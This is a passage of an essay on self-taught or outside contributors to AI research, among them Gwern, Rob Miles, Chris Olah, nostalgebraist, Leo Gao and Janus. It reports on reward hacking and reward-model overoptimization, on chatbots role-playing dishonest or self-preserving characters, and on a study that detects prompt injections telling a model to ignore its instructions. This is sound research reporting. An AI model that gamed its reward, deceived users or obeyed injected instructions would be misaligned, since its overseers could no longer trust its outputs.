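Gwern retrained GPT-2 on poems to generate poetry. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to some outside users in 2020, he tested it at length and published its output. He urged people to read such samples. No one would expect from GPT-3's scores on tests like LAMBADA that it could invent jokes or write a mostly working programming tutorial.

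Gwern learned from these experiments that a model's answers depend heavily on the prompt, the text a user gives it to start from. His slogan was that sampling a model's answers can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence, because a model that fails with one wording may succeed with another.

This is correct, and testers often forget it, but someone could use it to excuse any failure. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023), a blog post, argues that ChatGPT proved Gwern wrong, since the public will treat an ability that is hard to bring out as if it didn't exist. That is a point about products, and a hidden ability can still matter a great deal to someone trying to work out what the next model might do.

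His most technical criticism concerned tokens. GPT-3 receives each token as a number rather than as letters, so it has to infer spelling from indirect evidence. Gwern thought this explained much of its trouble with anagrams. Long numbers caused a similar problem, because the program that prepares the text may split two five-digit numbers in different places, which makes their digits hard to line up. He reported that writing the numbers with commas made GPT-3 markedly better at adding them. OpenAI's published arithmetic scores therefore understated what the model could do, and anyone with access could check this in a few minutes.

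### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

In 2022 Gwern posted on Reddit a long list of forecasts for the next two years. He has since added notes on how they turned out and a link to an outsider's evaluation from October 2024. The table combines his notes with later events.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Wrong |
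| Video would be the next medium that AI learned to generate well | Right |
| Someone would build a good music generator | Right: Suno and Udio |
| No model of PaLM's type would have more parameters | Probably right for the period: Meta's largest in 2024 had 405 billion |
| Neural networks would start to replace older methods for tables of data | "Largely true", in his view, though specialists in the older methods disagree |
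| The largest vision models would resist images altered to fool them | Unproven; researchers dropped the question |
| Models in use would go on learning from experience | Supported by research but not used in practice, according to Gwern |
| Self-driving cars would make no major progress | Wrong |

Gwern gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a proper score for his forecasts. He also judged most of the outcomes himself, and some of his verdicts are more generous than an outsider's might be.

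Gwern calls the first forecast his "most important wrong prediction". He had expected Google and its rivals to keep their best models behind the scenes, improving search results, while start-ups produced the striking applications. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity panicked the others into releasing their own. He says he doesn't feel bad about this one because nobody at OpenAI saw it coming either. But he had made a similar mistake in 2020, when he wrote that Google and DeepMind lacked the conviction to follow OpenAI and that few organisations would change course, and two years later he was listing their large models.

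Gwern was wrong about driverless cars for a similar reason. He expected the companies to be too cautious, and their vehicles too short of computing power, to benefit from the new models. *2024 AI reflections* describes its author commuting in a driverless car by the end of 2024. Gwern's view that China was "overrated probably" held up for about the length of his two-year forecast. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies then became leading makers of open models.

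Gwern made his best guess almost in passing, under "wildcards". He wondered whether mathematics might be near a sudden jump, since language models were getting better at both code and proofs. The jump did come, although most of it came after 2024.

He was better at forecasting what networks would be able to do than how companies would behave. His forecasts of when AGI will arrive are still unresolved. On the podcast in 2024, he said he was planning his life around AGI arriving in 2028, a date he credited to Anthropic. Until about 2010, he had expected it after 2050. He admitted that he overshot at least once, after DeepMind's Go program beat the best human players.

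### Who read him

Dwarkesh Patel's introduction to his interview with Gwern said he had "deeply influenced the people building AGI", but didn't name any of them. His traceable influence is narrower. Members of EleutherAI knew him and shared his view of scaling. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, who were outsiders themselves, cited his GPT-3 experiments in an early paper on how to write prompts, published in 2021. He also runs a Reddit forum that collects research on scaling.

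More recently, Gwern has met researchers in person. Yuxi Liu, a doctoral student at Berkeley's AI lab who works on scaling laws, described one meeting in *Dwarkesh Patel dinner party* (2025). The guests discussed the cost of models that keep learning after release, and one joked about measuring language models in units of "Gwernpower". Gwern also visited the Berkeley lab in 2025. People who study scaling for a living evidently found him worth talking to, though a dinner given by an admirer is weak evidence of his standing in the wider field.

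Readers in general were more generous. According to Gwern's notes in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he received a six-figure sum in donations within a few years of the interview, and the money sped up his move to the San Francisco area.

It is much harder to show that his essay changed what anyone built. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 when he started writing. Google and DeepMind turned to larger models over the next two years, but they could read OpenAI's papers themselves, and ChatGPT's success pushed them far harder than any essay could.

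### Who had the idea first

Gwern acknowledged that nearly every part of the argument was older than his essay. He credited Moravec; the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who were at OpenAI when it developed GPT-3. In 1998 Moravec predicted that computers cheap enough for ordinary researchers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. Around New Year 2012, in a post quoted in *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, Legg wrote that he expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", with basic vision, movement and language that it had mostly learned for itself.

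Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error in machines, came closest to the general claim. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019, he argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. By then, people had long supposed that intelligence was fundamentally about predicting sequences or compressing data, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out.

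OpenAI's staff measured the scaling curves, then spent millions of dollars betting that the curves would continue. The result surprised Gwern, who then wrote about it. The podcast title's description of him as the writer "who predicted AI trajectory" is therefore wrong for anything up to and including GPT-3.

Gwern recognised the importance of GPT-3 within weeks, when most of the field was unimpressed. He also drew existing work together into an argument. Sutton's essay is barely more than a thousand words long and doesn't discuss language models, while OpenAI's papers reported measurements and interpreted them cautiously. Gwern explained why the curves might lead to general intelligence, what could still go wrong, and why the people who had dismissed the idea should reconsider. Collins and Evans would call most of this a high level of interactional expertise. His datasets and his work on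 tokens were smaller but separate contributions.

### What a correct forecast proves

By Goldman's test of track record, Gwern's forecasts count for something. How much depends on how many separate things he got right. Suppose that someone who believes in scaling has a 90% chance of being right about each of four forecasts, on video, music and so on, and that anyone else has a 50% chance. Four hits out of four then favour the believer by

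(0.9 / 0.5)⁴ = 10.5 to 1.

The four correct forecasts are strong evidence for scaling, but much weaker evidence of Gwern's judgement on other matters. Anyone who shared Gwern's belief in scaling would probably have got the same four right, so they are not really independent successes.

A forecaster can also be right about scaling but wrong about the timing. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with getting scaling right and predicting the AI boom, but the report's central estimate, in the 2050s, now looks far too late. Moravec and Kurzweil, by contrast, were right about the timing without having good arguments for it, according to a remark in Liu's notes from the 2025 dinner. The remark was the answer when someone asked Gwern about his next essay, though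 the notes don't name the speakers.

Gwern's prediction most relevant to risk was that people would turn tools into agents. Companies now sell models that browse the web and carry out long tasks, much as he expected. This supports what he said about commercial incentives, and people can no longer take comfort in the hope that nobody would want AI systems to act by themselves. It doesn't show that such systems will pursue goals their developers never intended, which is a separate question about how training shapes them.

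Gwern's most important mistake was about how companies act under pressure from rivals, and their actions will partly determine how dangerous AI turns out to be.

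## Rob Miles's explanatory videos

Rob Miles makes YouTube videos that explain other people's research on AI safety. According to the AGI Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety*, Yudkowsky's writings first persuaded him to take the subject seriously, so he started from much the same argument that had brought MIRI few readers in machine learning.

Miles began on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing that features many computer scientists from the University of Nottingham, where he had studied. He later started his own channel. He also recorded an audio version of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of new research. Shah began the newsletter as a doctoral student at Berkeley, before joining DeepMind.

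Donations and grants pay for the videos on Miles's own channel, so he doesn't need advertising or a regular schedule. He told Clearer Thinking that he often abandons videos partway through, because he sees no point in making one if he would recommend somebody else's. At first he worried that a mistake might do harm, but he reasoned that if he didn't make the videos, someone less careful probably would.

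Viewers asked more questions than he could answer, so he built a bot called Stampy. It copied questions from YouTube comments to a chat server, where about a hundred of his donors wrote answers and voted on them, and it posted the approved answers back on YouTube. Votes counted for more when they came from people whose own answers had won votes. Everyone's score therefore depended on everyone else's, and Miles fixed his own at 1 to anchor the system. Suppose Ann's score is half of Miles's plus a quarter of Ben's, and Ben's is half of Ann's:

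Ann = 0.5 + 0.25 × Ben, and Ben = 0.5 × Ann.

The solution gives Ann a score of 0.57 and Ben a score of 0.29, and both scores derive from Miles's judgement. The project grew into aisafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI safety.

People can earn standing by explaining research, without producing new results, because researchers can easily check an explanation. Someone who knows a paper can watch a short video about it and tell whether the presenter understood it. Miles took this test of interactional expertise in public, with a paper that many machine learning researchers knew.

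### The paper and its vase

Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote the paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out in June 2016. Four of them (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano) were also the advisers who assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy that year.

Many researchers at the time didn't want to discuss the long term at all. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, recalls watching four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticing how often speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), suited that audience. They wrote that nobody needed to invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems. Google Research's announcement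 of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The first is negative side effects. If a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such side effect. When the reward depends on only one thing, the robot gives no weight to anything else, so it will do a great deal of damage for a tiny gain.

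One remedy is to penalise any change to the room. A designer could subtract from the robot's reward some multiple of *d*(*s*, *s*₀), the difference between the room's present state, *s*, and its starting state, *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues called this "very naive", because the robot would then resist every change, including changes that people make. They suggested comparing the outcome of the robot's plan with what would have happened if it had stood still.

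### What Miles kept and left out

Miles presented the paper on Computerphile in June 2017. The subtitles on VoiceTube, a site for language learners, show that he covered all five problems and replaced most of the technical language with examples. To explain side effects, he used a robot from his earlier videos that might run over a baby on its way to make the tea its owner asked for. He said that the paper proposes remedies, but he didn't describe them.

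Miles explained the penalty on change to Clearer Thinking in 2021. In his example, a robot has to fetch a cup of tea while a colleague makes coffee in the kitchen, and a vase is in the robot's path. Miles used no numbers, but as an illustration, suppose the robot loses 2 points for each thing that changes. Making tea always changes two things, the tea bags and the milk.

| Robot's plan | Reward for tea | After penalty for change since the start | After penalty for change compared with doing nothing |
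|---|---|---|---|
| Smash the vase | 10 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Walk round the vase | 9 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Walk round it and stop the colleague making coffee | 8 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

With no penalty for changing its surroundings, the robot smashes the vase. If the penalty counts every change since the start, the robot's best plan is to stop the colleague from making coffee, because that would count as a change too. Measuring changes against a world in which the robot does nothing fixes this, since she would have made the coffee anyway.

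All of this is in the paper, and Miles mostly swapped its illustrations for more familiar ones. To show that doing nothing isn't always safe, Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, while Miles uses a car already doing 70 miles an hour. Where they ask whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing, he points out that he wouldn't care if a robot came back from an errand with a different ten-pound note, but would care very much if it replaced a keepsake.

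Miles then criticised part of the paper. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a general solution might carry over from one task to another, because knocking over furniture is bad in almost any job. Miles was "not that enthusiastic", because which changes matter depends on what people value, and a system that understood those values well enough could probably do something cleverer than minimise change. His criticism is reasonable and shows that he could assess the idea as well as repeat it.

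The video left out substantive points as well as technical detail. One remedy in the paper is to limit a robot's "empowerment", a measure of how precisely its actions control its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues explain why the simple version fails. A button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, and a robot might break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. A viewer who wanted to work on side effects would need to know about these problems.

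Miles also left out the paper's statement that AI will probably be "overwhelmingly beneficial" and its claim that talk of extreme scenarios had made discussion needlessly speculative. He introduced the five problems as ones that people worried about "far-off" superintelligence could work on. This made the paper sound closer to his own concerns than its wording was, though it wasn't false, since Amodei and colleagues expected the problems to matter more as AI improved.

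He was also a little too hopeful. He said some of the work the paper proposed might be doable in a year or two, whereas Amodei and colleagues thought that fully solving reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole in its reward, would be very difficult. Nearly eight years after the video, Laidlaw was still working on how to define it in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025).

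Later in 2017, the DeepMind paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* introduced a test for side effects. A program moves through a small grid and earns its reward only by reaching a goal. A separate score subtracts 5 points if the program leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where it can never be moved again. The test let researchers compare programs by how much damage they did, which even a clear explanation of the problem could not do.

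### Borrowed standing

Computerphile used the paper to vouch for Miles. In its description of the video, as given in TheTVDB's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (Paper)* (2020), the channel says that AI safety "isn't just Rob Miles' hobby horse" and credits the paper to "some of the field's leading minds". The channel's many university presenters probably also helped Miles, since viewers who had just watched a lecturer explain encryption had some reason to trust the next speaker.

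But borrowing from a paper is risky for someone who doesn't understand it. Miles told viewers that the paper was free and that almost anyone could read it, so they could catch his mistakes. He also gained some standing of his own. Organisers in Cambridge chose him as the first speaker for a new series of AI safety meetups. The University of Cambridge notice, *Engineering Safe AI*, describes him as "known from Computerphile and his own YouTube channel" and doesn't mention a degree or employer.

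### Measuring the audience

By November 2023 Miles's channel had 145,000 subscribers, and its most popular video had about 600,000 views. The most detailed attempt to work out what such an audience is worth is Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Chen works at Manifund, which funds AI safety videos and, as his introduction to the study explains, wanted better estimates of what they achieve. The study multiplies the time people spend watching by three weights:

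quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm.

Qa is the importance of the audience, with a random person on Earth counted as 1. Qf is how well a minute of video conveys its message, with an average minute of Miles's videos counted as 1. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear.

Abramovitch first estimated that people had watched Miles for 31.6 million minutes, at a cost of $1 million. His weights for Miles multiplied to 12, all of it from the audience, which gives

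31.6 million × 12 / $1 million = 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Without the weights, the figure is 32 minutes per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen calculated that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10.

Miles corrected the study's inputs in comments on the forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. His own channel had 46.4 million minutes of viewing, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his Computerphile videos. By these figures, about two-thirds of his viewing time was on somebody else's channel. He said he had received only about $300,000 in grants and thought the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen replied that the $1 million probably included income Miles had given up.

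The weight of 12 is harder to defend. It came largely from an informal poll in which Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone named Miles first, and three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. But Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at a San Francisco venue called Mox and a local social event, and he acknowledged that this biased the results. Michaël Trazzi, a video maker whose work had received low weights, argued that Miles came to mind first because he was the earliest and one of the few to appear on camera.

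The ranking depends heavily on such judgements. When one commenter ranked ten channels by views per dollar alone, Miles came seventh, with 7, and Trazzi's TikTok account came first, with 217. Few people would conclude that money spent on the TikTok account does 31 times as much good as the same amount spent on Miles's explanations, but view counts don't measure how much better the explanations are.

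### Watching and changing one's mind

Several commenters objected that the study measured the wrong thing. One compared counting viewer minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Percy, a director of interactive films, pointed out that YouTube's figures show how long people watched, which is nearly all advertisers need, but not whether anyone understood the video or changed their mind. He recommended asking viewers questions before and after a video. He had an interest in recommending this, because his own films do it.

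Abramovitch agreed that he really wanted thought, career changes or letters to governments, and defended minutes watched as an imperfect proxy. As an example of a more direct measure, Trazzi cited a video that a smaller channel, Siliconversations, made solely to get viewers to email their political representatives. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. That measure would be unfair to Miles, because someone who watches an explanation at 17 may not choose a career for years.

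The attention was still cheap enough to interest funders. Mox, the venue where Abramovitch did much of his polling, used an estimate of 120 viewer minutes per dollar to argue for a paid three-month fellowship for 20 new video makers.

### Students and established researchers

Very little of this evidence concerns established machine learning researchers. Abramovitch said much of Miles's audience came from Computerphile, whose viewers are largely young people who enjoy academic puzzles in their spare time. Drew Spartz, who runs another AI safety channel, wrote that "a large chunk" of people in AI safety cite Miles as their entry point, but he gave no figures. The three people in Abramovitch's poll who credited Miles with their careers are anonymous, and nothing indicates that any of them was already a machine learning researcher when the videos changed their plans.

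The ideas themselves have reached university teaching. A 2026 lecture at the University of Illinois explains reward hacking with a program that learned to play pinball by nudging the table forever, so that the ball kept passing over the same scoring switch. Lecturers can take such examples straight from research papers, though. Shah's newsletter is better evidence that a working researcher trusted Miles, since Miles was reading Shah's summaries aloud to people in the field. But Shah already worked on AI safety and didn't need a video to persuade him that it mattered.

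## Others who entered through published findings

Four more people became known for a particular finding or idea: Chris Olah, Leo Gao, and two writers who use pseudonyms, nostalgebraist and Janus. Olah started out mostly explaining other people's research, much as Miles did, but went on to produce his own, which others now explain. These four cases make it less likely that Leahy, Gwern and Miles were flukes.

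Of the four, only Olah is known to have no degree. Nostalgebraist and Janus use pseudonyms, and the history on EleutherAI's website names Gao as a co-founder but doesn't mention his education.

### Chris Olah's drawings and circuits

Olah left university to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. He told the story in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which paid him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years. He thinks the approval helped him more than the money, because adults who had opposed his plans "totally came around".

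Olah spent about a year on 3D printers. He then attended a seminar in Toronto that Michael Nielsen ran to practise for a textbook he was writing on neural networks. Nielsen treated him much like a graduate student for six months to a year. Olah also spent a week writing an email to Yoshua Bengio, who accepted him as a doctoral student even though he had no undergraduate degree, but Olah didn't take the place. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, offered him an internship at Google Brain, which then had about 30 people. The internship lasted two years.

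He offered an unusual combination of skill in illustration and knowledge of machine learning. By his own account neither was exceptional, but for a while he may have been the best in the world at doing both together. He wrote his illustrated blog posts for people in the field, whereas most of Miles's viewers were outside it.

In 2017 Olah and Shan Carter, also of Google Brain, launched Distill, an online journal for explanations and interactive articles. They hoped it would persuade institutions to count such work as real publications. Nielsen sat on its steering committee, according to Y Combinator's *Distill*. Distill (2018) reported that the journal had published 12 papers by August 2018, averaging 23 citations each. Volunteer editors could spend 20 to 80 hours improving a single article.

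Three years later the editors were burnt out and suspended the journal. In Distill (2021), they explained that they no longer believed in the original idea, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and the journal didn't sway conservative ones. If they were right, publishing in better venues would not have helped MIRI much either.

Olah's best-known research appeared in Distill in March 2020, when he was at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied networks that recognise images. Each neuron in such a network computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it, and the weights set how much each earlier neuron counts. Olah and colleagues made three claims:

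1. Networks contain "features", which respond to something a person can name, such as a curve at a certain angle.
2. The weights between features form "circuits" that a person can read like a small program.
3. Similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

In one circuit that recognises dogs' heads, some neurons respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right. A later neuron combines their outputs and responds to heads facing either way. Other neurons are harder to interpret. *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item on the article, mentions some that respond to both cars and dogs.

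The claims were controversial. A follow-up, *Curve Detectors*, reported curve-detecting neurons in every vision model the team had examined in detail, but acknowledged that researchers still disagreed about whether networks consist of meaningful features. A Princeton course has since included Olah and colleagues' article in its materials. Evan Hubinger of MIRI recommended *Zoom In* to alignment researchers because its claims were specific and testable enough to build a field on.

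Olah says he wants to understand neural networks partly for safety and partly because it seems "crazy" that nobody knows how they work. At Google Brain he tried a few times to discuss effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and treats AI risk as a major cause. His colleagues, he recalls, "were just confused by me". He had been at Google for some time before his concern became easy to see in 2016, when he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Vision researchers could study curve detectors without sharing his concern about safety.

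### The logit lens

In 2020 nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong, describing something they had noticed while working with GPT-2 and hadn't seen reported elsewhere. The post gave researchers a simple way to see a language model's prediction partway through its computation.

GPT-2 turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in the full-size model. The list then passes through 48 layers, each of which adds its results to the list instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model has to turn the list into a prediction. Each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary has its own list of 1,600 numbers. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives the token a score, called a logit. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

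probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens.

Nostalgebraist's idea, the "logit lens", was to apply this last step early. It takes the list from a middle layer and converts it into probabilities as if the remaining layers added nothing.

A toy model with three tokens and lists of two numbers shows the calculation, with some rescaling left out. Suppose it has just processed "a model with 175". Its list is (1, 0) halfway through, and the later layers add (−1, 1), so the final list is (0, 1).

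| Token | Token's own list | Halfway score | Halfway probability | Final score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| million | (2, 0) | 2 | 67% | 0 | 9% |
| billion | (1, 1) | 1 | 24% | 1 | 24% |
| comma | (0, 2) | 0 | 9% | 2 | 67% |

GPT-2 did much the same when nostalgebraist ran it on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" in earlier layers and a comma in the final layer, while the correct word was "billion". After "an aut", it showed "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") in early layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones.

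The first layers usually gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right grammatical type. The middle layers often gave a fairly good guess, which later layers refined. But some patterns emerged surprisingly late. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word became its top guess only in the very last layers.

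The lens isn't guaranteed to work, because each layer could in principle store its information in a different code. Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 mostly uses the same code throughout. The first is that adding to a list is easiest if its code stays the same. The second is that training penalises the squares of the parameters, which favours many small changes over one large one. As a rough illustration, one change of size 10 adds a penalty of 10² = 100, while ten changes of size 1 add a penalty of 10 × 1² = 10.

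In the post, nostalgebraist first claimed that the model discards its input almost immediately. Two commenters pointed out that nostalgebraist had compared each layer only with the final output, and suggested comparing it with the input too. Nostalgebraist added plots of this comparison to the post and credited both commenters. The plots showed that the model preserved some input tokens, including "plasma", much better than others. Readers could repeat the experiments in an online notebook.

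### How the tuned lens corrected it

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models and found it worked badly on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. Keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) later showed that the lens also failed on other models, including BLOOM and a small version of Meta's OPT. In more than half the layers of those two models, the lens's top prediction was often just the token the model had been given.

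Even where the guesses looked sensible, the lens favoured some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over a large sample of text and compared them with the model's final predictions. For most layers of the larger GPT-Neo, the gap was 4 to 5 bits, so the lens gave a typical token in the model's own predictions between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the probability the model gave it. The gap between a small Pythia model and one about 75 times as large was only 0.0068 bits, or less than 1%.

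To explain why this matters, they used the same kind of betting argument as MIRI. Anyone who knew which tokens the lens favoured could bet against it and profit. They cited the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1926 work, an essay by Yudkowsky and MIRI's paper on logical induction, so machine learning researchers did eventually make minor use of MIRI's paper, as one of several references for an old idea.

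Their "tuned lens" takes the list from a middle layer, *h*, and adjusts it before reading it:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(A*h* + *b*).

*b* is a fixed list of numbers that makes up for what the skipped layers usually add. *A* is a table of numbers that converts the middle layer's code into the final layer's. Suppose the toy model stored its two numbers in the opposite order halfway through, so that (0, 1) meant "million" there. The logit lens would wrongly output a comma. If *A* swaps the numbers, the tuned lens gets (1, 0) and outputs "million" again.

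Each layer needs its own *A* and *b*. Belrose and colleagues trained them to match the model's final prediction, whether or not it was correct, so that the lens would show what the model had already computed without adding information. Training a full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens.

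A lens could still pick up information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues erased parts of the list and measured the effect on the lens and on the model's final output. In one layer of a Pythia model, the parts with the largest effect on the lens also tended to have the largest effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean exactly the same order).

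They also tried to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it. They tested this on nine sets of multiple-choice questions by adding a command to ignore other instructions and print a wrong answer. They detected the attack almost perfectly on five sets by tracking how the tuned lens's predictions changed from layer to layer. However, an existing method that uses a single layer did better than the tuned lens on two sets and worse on only one.

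Most of the paper's authors were at EleutherAI, and one was Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. They credited nostalgebraist with inventing the original lens and thanked them for discussions that led to the paper. Bau Lab, a university research group, also teaches the method and credits it to "an anonymous blog post". People were still linking to the post in July 2026. The post contains nothing about AI risk, so researchers who used the lens could not have learned from the post whether nostalgebraist was worried about it.

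### Leo Gao's curve

Gao moved from EleutherAI to OpenAI and worked on a problem that had concerned alignment researchers for years. Companies often train a chatbot with a "reward model", a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. The reward model is an imperfect copy of people's judgement. If it has learned that longer answers are usually better, a chatbot trained to raise its score may keep making its answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

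Nobody had measured this carefully, because it would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, whose scores they treated as correct. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" models on most of those judgements. They then selected answers, or trained a model to produce answers, that the proxies scored highly, and checked how the gold model scored them.

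The simplest way to do this is to generate *n* answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. Let *d* measure how far this moves the chatbot's answers from its usual ones:

*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold score |
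|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true quality rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising, so someone who could see only that score would not know when to stop. Training the chatbot by reinforcement learning, the usual method, gave a similar curve, with β ln *d* in place of β*d*.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies were harder to exploit. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance, whatever its size.

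Gao and colleagues argue in their introduction that understanding this effect could be critical for avoiding "dangerous misalignment of future AI systems". They end their review of earlier work by citing reasons to expect misalignment, including a 2015 paper led by Soares, and two works on how misalignment could lead to catastrophe. They also analyse their results using a classification, which Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had helped write, of the ways that optimizing a measure can go wrong. The experiment didn't cover one category, in which a system deliberately manipulates the measure, because the models weren't capable enough to do this. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas might no longer hold for models that are. The gold model also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they really want.

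Other researchers built on the measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, though another simple curve fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the 2022 paper its closest experimental forerunner, but notes that the earlier paper found no clear law for the amount of training data.

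Gao's co-author John Schulman had helped found OpenAI, and the work needed OpenAI's models and computers. Gao's engineering at EleutherAI is therefore better evidence of how he got the job than this paper, which is evidence of what he could do once he had it.

### Janus and role play

Janus had spent a long time experimenting with GPT-3 and built Loom, a tool that shows a story's possible continuations as a branching tree, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*. In September 2022 Janus published "Simulators" on LessWrong. Writers on AI risk had usually imagined AI as an agent that pursues goals, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains, Janus argued that GPT is instead a simulator, which can produce many different characters, or "simulacra", without being any of them.

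The blogger Domenic said the post "blew my mind" but was too dense to send to friends, and wrote a simpler version.

Eight months after Janus's post, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) brought the idea into the academic literature with *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which cited Janus for it and later appeared in Nature. Murray Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London. Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who had cited Gwern's GPT-3 experiments two years earlier, listed EleutherAI as their affiliation.

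Shanahan and colleagues' main example is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. Suppose the chatbot has said that the object is an animal, lives in the sea and is bigger than a person. The player gives up, and the chatbot says it was a whale. If the player has the chatbot generate that last answer again, it may say a shark. It had never settled on an object and was only producing answers consistent with the earlier ones. Shanahan and colleagues argued that a chatbot's character works the same way. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some out.

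They also used the idea to distinguish three kinds of false statement. If a user regenerates a reply several times, a chatbot that is making things up will give varied answers, while one that has learned outdated facts will keep giving the same wrong answer. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer may be consistent within a conversation but tell buyers different lies depending on what each already knows, so a person can catch it by posing as two buyers.

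This is a way of describing chatbots more than a measured result. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had not yet had the further training that turns them into commercial products, and said the distinction between simulator and character might no longer hold after that training.

They conclude that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a real person under threat, especially if it can send email or use a bank account. Stories about AI that turns on people are common in training text, so the chatbot has plenty of examples to copy.

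Janus's name was more easily left out of citations. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) uses the simulator idea to make chatbots better at conversation and credits the idea to Shanahan and colleagues. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites the *Nature* version. This fits Miles's suspicion that people cite the highest-status source they can.

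### The people missing from the list

These four cases show that Leahy, Gwern and Miles were not alone, but all four were chosen because they succeeded. Nobody has counted how many people without the usual credentials published careful work in the same years. If there were 400 and researchers took up only these four, the success rate would be 1%, compared with 10% if there were 40.

It is also hard to tell what the successful people did right. All four produced something that a researcher could test or reuse, but that would explain very little if nine in ten of the people whom nobody noticed did the same.

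Distill's records are one of the few sources on work that might have gone unnoticed. The journal received 59 entries for its 2018 prize but had not awarded the prize by that August. Some entries were lecture series many hours long, and the editors had no good process for judging them.

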